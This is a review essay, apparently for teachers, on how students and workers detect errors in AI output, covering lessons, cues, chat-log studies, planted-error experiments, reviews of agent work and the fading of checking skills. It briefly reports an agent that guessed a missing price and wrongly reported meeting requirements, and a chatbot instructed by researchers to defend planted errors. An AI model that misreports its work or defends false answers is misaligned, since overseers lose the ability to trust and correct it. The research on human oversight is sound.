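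### Cues compared with lessons

Notes and highlights work only if somebody knows where the errors are likely to be before the user sees the output. Cabrera and colleagues argue that notes can help until developers fix the model, since fixing one failure can cause others and may need a lot of new training data. A teacher needs to know only the general pattern of errors. The student then has to find each case, which is harder but also works with a chatbot whose maker provides no notes. Forcing designs need no knowledge of the errors, but they can't help someone who has no idea how to do the task.

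None of these experiments removed the cue and tested people again later, so they can't show whether people learned anything lasting. In the review task, accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per item with notes, but the notes were shown throughout. At Accenture, people who saw highlights were no more likely than others to say they knew what types of error to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes the MIT researcher Renée Gosline, who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. The result could equally mean that people fixed the marked passages without learning the kinds of mistake ChatGPT makes, which failure-mode analysis is supposed to teach.

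Cues may also lose their effect even while they are still shown. Bo and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. Their participants saw the reminder only four times, whereas a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times. Cabrera and colleagues therefore recommend reserving notes for common or serious failures.

Unlike a one-time lesson, a cue can take time at every use. In the experiment with Theta, people took about 11 seconds longer when sources were added to a bare answer that was right, and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the average is about 15 seconds, so after about 480 answers the sources would have taken as much time as the two-hour French workshop. But people who have had a lesson also need time to check answers, and good cues can reduce that time, as the retrieved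 passages did.

Cues differ more from each other than from lessons in how they affect people's acceptance of correct output. Sources made people accept more right answers, and notes may have done the same for items that had no note. Highlights based on word probabilities and the forcing designs seem to have led people to reject some good advice, though less than the Estonian text did. The Accenture article does not report how much correct text people removed. A general lesson on AI errors can make people doubt every passage, while a cue that marks one passage gives them no direct reason to doubt the others.

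## How people check AI output in ordinary use: logs, interviews and surveys

Most people in the experiments on lessons and cues knew that researchers were testing their judgment. A student using a chatbot for coursework usually has no planted error to find and gets no reward for finding one. Researchers have used chat logs, journals and surveys to study what students do in that situation. Because none of these studies tested a lesson, they describe the habits a lesson would have to change but can't show whether failure-mode analysis changes them.

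### Correct help that students ignored

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations between 182 students and GPT-4 at a private American university in autumn 2023. The students attended group sessions for introductory courses in subjects such as chemistry and economics, where other students normally helped them. In three weeks of the term, the chatbot replaced these helpers for the first half hour of the sessions while students worked on a quiz, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers.

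Each conversation received four yes-or-no labels: whether ChatGPT's statements were correct, whether they addressed the student's question, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final answer was right. GPT-4o assigned the first three labels, and teaching assistants graded the final answers. The table rearranges the published counts.

| ChatGPT's help | Followed, answer right | Followed, answer wrong | Not followed, answer right | Not followed, answer wrong |
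|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant (212) | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant (47) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong (56) | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Students ignored correct, relevant help in 81 of 212 conversations (38%), and 46 of those 81 ended in a wrong answer. They followed wrong help in 30 of 56 conversations (54%).

The published categories are easy to misread. Two share the name "inappropriate reliance", and a note under the original table lists 46 conversations for one of them, which contains only 1. The 46 belong to "inappropriate self-reliance", which means ignoring correct help and then answering wrongly. The text also counts the 39 "unguided failures" among attempts that ChatGPT guided, although the student did not follow ChatGPT in any of them.

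Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. They point out that more students ignored correct help and failed (46) than followed wrong help and failed (13). But ChatGPT gave correct, relevant help almost four times as often as wrong help, so students had many more chances to ignore correct help. They ignored it and failed in 22% of the cases where ChatGPT gave it, and followed wrong help and failed in 23% of the cases where ChatGPT gave wrong help.

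Students followed correct, relevant help only slightly more often than wrong help (62% compared with 54%, a d′ of about 0.2), and a gap this small could easily be chance. The labels are also rough, because a conversation counted as wrong if any of ChatGPT's messages contained an error. A student could therefore follow the sound part and succeed, which may be why 17 of the 30 students who followed "wrong" help still got the right answer. The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against people's on fewer than 30 conversations, and the labels agreed more than 85% of the time.

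Half of the students who followed correct help still answered wrongly. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, presumably using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. A physics lesson might have prevented this mistake, unlike a lesson about AI errors.

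These students already ignored a lot of good help, so a lesson that only made them more suspicious could do harm. But they may not be typical of students in late 2026. They had little experience with ChatGPT, they were used to human helpers, and nearly half of them (87 of 182) consulted ChatGPT on only one question.

### Errors that leave no trace

Students in a more recent study seem much happier with AI output. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) studied journals by 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney. Over ten weeks in 2026, the students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools and rated the accuracy of each output. They rated 790 (82%) as perfect, 167 as having minor flaws, and 5 (0.5%) as having major errors.

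It's tempting to read this as an error rate, or as evidence that students rarely meet serious errors. But an output whose error the student missed also goes down as perfect. The share of outputs that students mark as flawed depends on three unknown quantities:

share marked as flawed = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that contain an error, h is the share of those errors that students notice, and f is the share of sound outputs that they wrongly mark as flawed. The students marked about 18 in every 100 outputs. Two very different situations would produce that number:

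| In every 100 outputs | Few errors, careful students | Many errors, careless students |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an error | 10 | 50 |
| Errors noticed | 9 | 15 |
| Sound outputs wrongly marked | 9 | 3 |
| Total marked as flawed | 18 | 18 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 35 |

The ratings can't distinguish these situations. An expert could, by checking a random sample of the outputs, including those that students had rated perfect.

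The journal may also have encouraged high ratings because "perfect" was the quickest answer. Students who gave an output any lower rating had to describe how they had intervened. Only 25 of the 145 students used both "perfect" and "minor flaws", so the ratings may reflect individual students' habits as much as the quality of the outputs.

The journals are more informative about the problems students did notice. Of the 172 outputs they marked as flawed, 128 fit the task poorly, for example because they were too generic or went beyond the scope of the project. Only 29 contained something incorrect, which is 3% of all exchanges. One student designing a workflow for a medical device found the reply too general and gave the model more details about the device. Students mostly edited the output or changed their request. They rejected the output in only 11 of the 149 cases where the researchers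 could tell what the student had done.

These results support Mahmoud's advice to include plausible but unsuitable output in exercises. But the course was about requirements and design, and students who mainly write code might report more outright errors. Shakiba and Chaffey acknowledge that students may have adapted some outputs they rated perfect without reporting the changes.

Chat logs contain only what students type, but they don't depend on students' ratings. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, which contained 10,536 messages over an academic year. Only 7 of the 36 showed explicit trust calibration, such as asking whether ChatGPT was sure or objecting that an answer made no sense. The phrase "are you sure" appears six times in the logs, compared with 1,391 times for "group of answer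 choices", which students copied along with multiple-choice questions.

The other 29 students did not necessarily believe everything ChatGPT told them. Ammari and colleagues put corrections of particular errors in a separate category, such as when one student noticed that ChatGPT had left the density out of an engineering equation. Students also rarely went from correcting an answer to questioning whether ChatGPT was reliable in general. A student who checks an answer in a textbook leaves no record of it in the chat.

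The end of a conversation can be just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT gave a student looking for recent young-adult novels an invented title with a detailed plot summary. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT suggested only bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as an unspoken judgment that ChatGPT was unreliable. That's possible, but the student may equally have left to look for the book.

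The figure of 7 in 36 is therefore the share of students who openly questioned ChatGPT's reliability, not the share who checked its output. Some of the logs also come from old models, whose replies gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. Researchers could use logs like these to measure whether a lesson leads students to ask more follow-up questions, but not whether fewer errors end up in their coursework.

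### What students can do when someone asks them to check

To count missed errors, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic physics problems. Two contained errors that the model had made on its own and made repeatedly when asked the same question again. Students judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence, without using AI.

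| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

Students rejected the wrong solutions 92.1% of the time and accepted the right ones 78.9% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 2.2, far above the 0.4 or so in the pooled experiments on AI advice. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students do not reliably detect wrong solutions, but students made more mistakes about the right ones. (One sentence in the paper states this comparison the wrong way round.)

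Even such good detection would bring little benefit when most output is right. With 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, these students would make about 82 correct decisions, compared with 80 for someone who accepts everything. They would catch about 18 wrong solutions but also reject about 17 right ones. A lesson for them would need to reduce false alarms more than missed errors. But 12 of the 16 false alarms came from one problem, so the students may have found that problem hard rather than being too suspicious of AI in general.

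Students who used AI more often got fewer of the four judgments right (a correlation of −0.36, p = .025). Deutsch and Oca describe this as worse detection of hallucinations, but in 16 of the study's 22 mistakes students rejected a correct solution, so frequent users may have been too suspicious instead of too trusting. Weaker students may also use AI more. With 38 students and four problems, the study can't separate these explanations.

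The Estonian students accepted about half of the wrong answers they saw, while the engineering students accepted fewer than one in ten. Subject knowledge probably explains part of the difference, since all the engineering students had taken or were taking a relevant physics course. Their only task was also to judge the solutions, so they may catch fewer errors while working on an assignment.

### Habits that went with keeping errors

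Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, set tasks closer to ordinary work and still knew where the errors were, because they had planted them in the chatbot's answers. They gave 77 people a GPT-4 chatbot and 15 minutes for each task. Participants ranked items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The planted errors included a changed detail from the article and a wrong admission price. Participants could check the summary against the article and look up the travel details on the web.

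For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance like this:

overreliance score = planted errors in the person's final text / all planted errors

For the survival task, the researchers compared the ranking each person made with the chatbot to one they made without it. People did worse with the chatbot. A browser extension also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software grouped similar stretches of this activity, and the researchers looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low scores.

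| Task | Lower overreliance | Higher overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Summary | Read the task page first, then made small edits in particular places | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks |
| Survival ranking | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked several items alone | Returned to the chatbot for each item |

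These patterns fit the idea that careful people think about the task before they rely on the chatbot. But the link between pasting and overreliance is partly a result of the scoring. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs brings in more of the planted errors, while someone who writes a very short summary may keep few errors without having noticed any. The score also ignores correct information that people left out, so the experiment doesn't measure underreliance. Because everyone had to use the chatbot under time pressure, they may have checked less than they would at home.

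For teachers, the most useful finding is that doubting the chatbot wasn't enough to prevent overreliance. In the survival task, nine people tended to pause and then question the chatbot, yet they had high overreliance scores. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant argued with the chatbot and reported that it had been convincing. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it again could not reveal them. An ordinary chatbot may change its answer when questioned, but it may do so even when its first answer was right. In both cases, the student needs evidence from another source.

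In *Think Before You Accept*, a 2026 study of AI suggestions on students' writing, some students rejected a suggestion because they couldn't verify the theory or journal it named. Others saw that a claim contradicted what they knew about learning. A third group was unsure and wanted to read more before accepting the claim, which would help only if they did the reading.

A lesson could teach students to look outside the chat when they have doubts, but none of this evidence shows that such a lesson would work. The habits in the table may result from being careful rather than cause it. If so, telling students to paste less would slow them down without helping them notice errors. A randomised trial could show whether the lesson works.

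### What students say about checking

Surveys can cover what logs leave out, such as a check in a textbook or a student's reasons for not checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. These figures can't be compared directly with the 7 in 36 from the chat logs, because the studies used different participants and measures. Participants who said "always" may not have meant that they looked up every claim, and some may have only asked themselves whether the answer sounded right.

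Some surveys mainly measure how much students value checking AI output, rather than whether they do it. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States. "Evaluation literacy" had the highest average of the survey's measures, 3.52 out of 4, but six of its eight questions are about how important students think it is to do things such as compare AI output with trusted sources.

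Self-reports are more useful for learning how students experience their own habits. Manikonda and colleagues asked students about early reliance (turning to AI before thinking independently, searching in the usual way or asking an instructor) and about harms such as stress, lower motivation and weaker critical thinking. More early reliance was clearly associated with more reported harm among students with high evaluation literacy (a slope of 0.69), but hardly at all among those with low evaluation literacy (0.03).

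Students who care about checking may be more likely to notice, or admit, what they lose by asking AI first. This is a simpler explanation of the result than that valuing evaluation makes early reliance more harmful. If so, some of the students who report no harm may be those who most need a lesson in checking. The survey can't test this, because it has no independent measure of harm and collected all its answers at one time.

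Students' accounts of their own progress may also partly reflect improvements in the AI tools. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, analysed questionnaires from 313 university students in China and interviewed 18. Students found it harder to improve at evaluating AI output than at other AI skills. Some interviewees said they had learned to match their checks to the task, while others described dependence or skipped reasoning. Some also attributed part of their improvement to better AI tools. A student who meets fewer errors may feel better at handling them without having learned anything.

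Stated attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), cited by Shakiba and Chaffey, found that neither the trust nor the scepticism students expressed reliably predicted whether they checked AI output. The French workshop trial likewise found only a weak link between pupils' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. The engineering students who felt more confident about detecting AI errors tended to judge the four solutions slightly less well, though this could be chance (p = .066).

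A teacher who surveys a class before and after a lesson may see little change even if the lesson works, because students like those at Rensselaer already rate checking at about 3.5 out of 4. Their ratings can't rise much further, even though the way they actually check AI output may still have plenty of room to improve.

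## Checking output when errors are rare or hard to see

Errors that students can see at a glance, such as a database link to a column that doesn't exist, are the easiest to teach with. They are also the easiest for software to remove, because a program can detect them without understanding the content. The remaining errors tend to be rarer and harder to see, so students who have practised mainly on obvious errors may not be ready for them.

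### Why invalid formats and broken references go first

Programs often request a model's output in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A JSON schema lists the fields an answer must have and the type of value each one holds. If the schema requires a gift's weight to be a whole number, the answer `{"gift_name": "kite", "weight_grams": "light"}` breaks it. A validator, a program that compares answers with the schema, rejects the answer, and the software can prompt the model to try again.

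Software can also prevent the error. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, the software rules out every token that would break the format, then picks from the rest. After `"weight_grams":` it would allow a number but not the word "light". The same method can limit a model to existing column names.

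Current models rarely break a required format, even when it isn't enforced. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions about encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4's answers matched the required schema 99.3% of the time. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 followed the required format in 98.8% of cases on different tasks, with strict enforcement switched off. Neither test covered links between database tables, but a database can also automatically reject a link to a missing column.

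### Right form, wrong content

Validators check an output's form, so they can't catch a kite's weight given as 3,000 grams when it should be 300. In the test by Singh and colleagues, the best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of individual values exactly right on encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. One wrong answer listed "American country music artist" as an occupation when the source supported only "country music artist". The answer had the right fields and types, so it passed every format check.

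The scoring was strict, giving a model no credit for writing "United States" instead of "American" or for listing the right items in the wrong order. With partial credit, GPT-5.4's score across all sources rises from 79.8% to 86.9%. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models may do better in ordinary use. Even so, wrong values were far more common than broken formats.

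Enforcing a format can turn a visible error into a hidden one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that forcing small models to follow a schema made more of their answers valid, but shifted errors towards wrong answers in valid form. Software can fix invalid JSON by asking the model again, but a wrong value in valid JSON doesn't trigger a retry.

People may assume that a passed check rules out errors it doesn't test for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), cites research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. A lesson on broken links could strengthen this habit, because running the script often exposes broken links.

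Omissions may be even harder to spot, though the evidence comes from AI reviewers, not people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The first set of errors was too basic to be a useful test, so Litvak had to delete information as well as insert mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

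### Reviewing the work of an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching several websites and combining what it finds. A tidy final answer can hide a mistake in one of those steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how people review such work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

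In the first study, people used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official site but decided to trust it anyway.

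The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can apparently reassure people, as fluent prose does, even when the agent carried out a step badly.

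For the third study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new people judged four results with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
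| Confidence when they accepted a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy. Judging by the averages, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The entire difference in accuracy comes from two correct results that people rejected with the original display.

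The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally sure either way. The researchers had written the new display's contents by hand to match the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. They suspect that these ticks added to the false confidence. With only 12 participants, the effect is very uncertain, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

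Many participants checked the parts with clear right and wrong answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Exercises on crude errors could encourage people to focus on those same parts. In the aquarium task, asking where each price came from would have been more useful.

### Giving people a list of errors

Teaching students the main categories of error might help them find more errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea with ten scientists. Each scientist wrote 12 questions about their own papers, and a system built on Mixtral, an old and fairly small model, answered them. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through a 34-question checklist based on the researchers' schema, which sorts 20 patterns of error into seven groups.

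The checklist did not notably help the ten scientists recognize incorrect answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think this is because the scientists had little room to improve, since all ten had already noted at least one kind of incorrect answer without help. The result therefore doesn't show that such lists are useless.

The results table shows that one of the ten scientists noted invented citation details before seeing the checklist and eight noted them with it, though the text names only five of the eight. Before the checklist, only one of the ten had deliberately checked whether the citations were right. The researchers suggest that the others didn't know invented citation details were a common fault, or found checking too much work in the time available.

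A list of errors may help most when people could easily confirm an error but don't think to look for it. The evidence for this is weak, because the scientists always used the checklist second, after they had already spent time on the answers. The researchers also counted how many scientists noted each kind of error, but not how many errors the scientists missed or sound passages they wrongly criticised. And the scientists were judging answers about their own papers, so they had subject knowledge that students often lack.

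### What happens when errors become rare

Errors were common in the agent studies and in the scientists' answers, but a student using a strong model for routine work may see dozens of correct outputs in a row. The closest evidence on how people look for rare problems comes from visual search, such as checking luggage X-rays for weapons or medical scans for tumours.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in the original experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

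Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. Making targets rare left people much more inclined to answer that no target was present, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. It did not significantly change d′, a measure of their ability to tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller.

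The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Similarly, a student who carefully checks twenty error-free outputs mostly learns that there were no errors to catch.

Some of this change is sensible. If only 10 in 1,000 physics solutions were wrong, then at the same rates as before, the engineering students who judged GPT-5.1's work would catch 9 of them but also reject 209 correct ones, so only about 4% of their rejections would be justified. After a lesson full of errors, students need to become less suspicious of a model that makes few, while still checking its work.

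### Planted errors at work

Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection to keep screeners alert. The system inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that the threat was not real. Agencies use the results for training and to find screeners whose performance has dropped.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts and feedback helped students find a larger share of the other Ts, while false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

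A second experiment, with 160 students, used two kinds of target, T and O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not lead them to examine more of the display. A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and not through the feedback alone.

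Planted targets have worked less well in other studies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that improved detection, but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people examine each scan.

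The second experiment suggests that students who practise on broken links may learn to look only for broken links. Similarly, practice with missed alarms did not lead the spacecraft trainees to check false diagnoses more thoroughly. But spotting a letter is very different from judging a database. A student who understands why a link must lead to an existing row has learned an idea, which may transfer to new errors better than a learned shape does. None of these studies trained people on crude errors in a model's output and then tested them on subtle ones. Until one does, it is safer to assume that students need practice with both.

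### When a check is worth its cost

People who expect few errors have good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much less, in a mathematical model with these costs:

- Finding an error, if there is one, takes 5 minutes on average.
- Fixing it takes 10 minutes.
- Missing it costs someone 600 minutes later.

Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error. If it does, the first moments of checking find it at a rate of one-fifth per minute, and each find saves 600 − 10 = 590 minutes. Checking is worth starting when the expected saving per minute is more than the minute it takes:

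q × 1/5 × 590 > 1, or q > 0.85%

If a missed error wastes only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 10%. A student might therefore be right to check output for a dissertation but not for rough notes, even if the model is equally reliable on both.

The longer a person checks without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains, so at some point further checking is no longer worthwhile. The best checking time is 5 × ln(q / 0.85%) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

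| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a more reliable AI saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work until errors fall below the threshold. Someone who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error, when 10% do, checks for less than a minute and lets through ten times as many errors as necessary. By Lijo's calculation, this wastes about 33 minutes per draft once the later consequences are included, while overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes. However, the model assumes that checkers never raise a false alarm, so it leaves out one of the main drawbacks of being too suspicious.

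Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, every review included at least one check and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no checks, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the remaining errors came from failing to check rather than from poor judgment. The instructions also stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, which students rarely know.

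### How the skill of checking fades

When an AI makes few errors, people also get less practice at finding them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explore this with theory and simulation. They imagine an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Staff and checker contribute separate evidence, which adds up as follows:

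d′² = what untrained people can detect + trained human skill + the checker's contribution

Staff lose part of their trained skill in each period, and restoring it through practice and training costs money. A better checker reduces how much extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less skill. In the simulation, staff wrongly flag 5% of sound cases throughout.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
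|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker does best on ordinary days but worst on the day the checker fails. It recovers because it starts retraining at once, though this doesn't help with errors that arrive before the training takes effect. These numbers depend on the costs and rates that Gan and Gan chose, so they illustrate how skill could be lost, not how much people lose in practice.

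The closest real evidence cited is from colonoscopy. Before clinics introduced AI to help find precancerous growths, doctors found at least one in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Doctors may have lost some skill, but the study was observational, so differences between patients or in doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

Gan and Gan recommend planting errors to measure checking skill when natural errors are too rare. People judge new cases without their usual AI help. Some cases contain planted errors, and the rest are known to be sound. The tester has to count false alarms as well as misses. The test can't show how often such errors occur naturally, or whether people would catch kinds of error that weren't planted. It also needs many cases. Even with 100 flawed and 100 sound ones, the standard error of d′ is about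 0.25.

Students could lose skill in the same way if they learn to check designs in October and then let a model design for them until June. Short exercises without AI later in the year might prevent this, and would show the teacher how much students had forgotten.

### What to update when models change

The examples need replacing first. Each term, a teacher can give the current model the course's own tasks and collect the errors it makes on its own. Errors that a validator catches need only a few minutes of class time, mainly to show students how to run the validator. The teacher can spend the time saved on wrong values in the right format, missing requirements and guesses that look like facts. Students who use agents also need practice tracing a result back to the step that produced it.

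The error rate that students hear also needs updating, and a small sample can easily mislead. If a teacher checks k outputs carefully and finds no errors, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

A model that produces 30 correct outputs in a row could still have an error rate of almost 10%. To show that the rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, a teacher would need 352 consecutive correct outputs on the same kind of task. Few teachers have time to check that many, but several courses could share their records.

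A practice set may need a much higher error rate than the model's real output, or students would spend most of the lesson finding nothing. In that case, the teacher should tell them the model's real error rate and later test them on a set with only a few errors. Every example should be labeled with the date and the model's name, so that teachers can see when to replace it.
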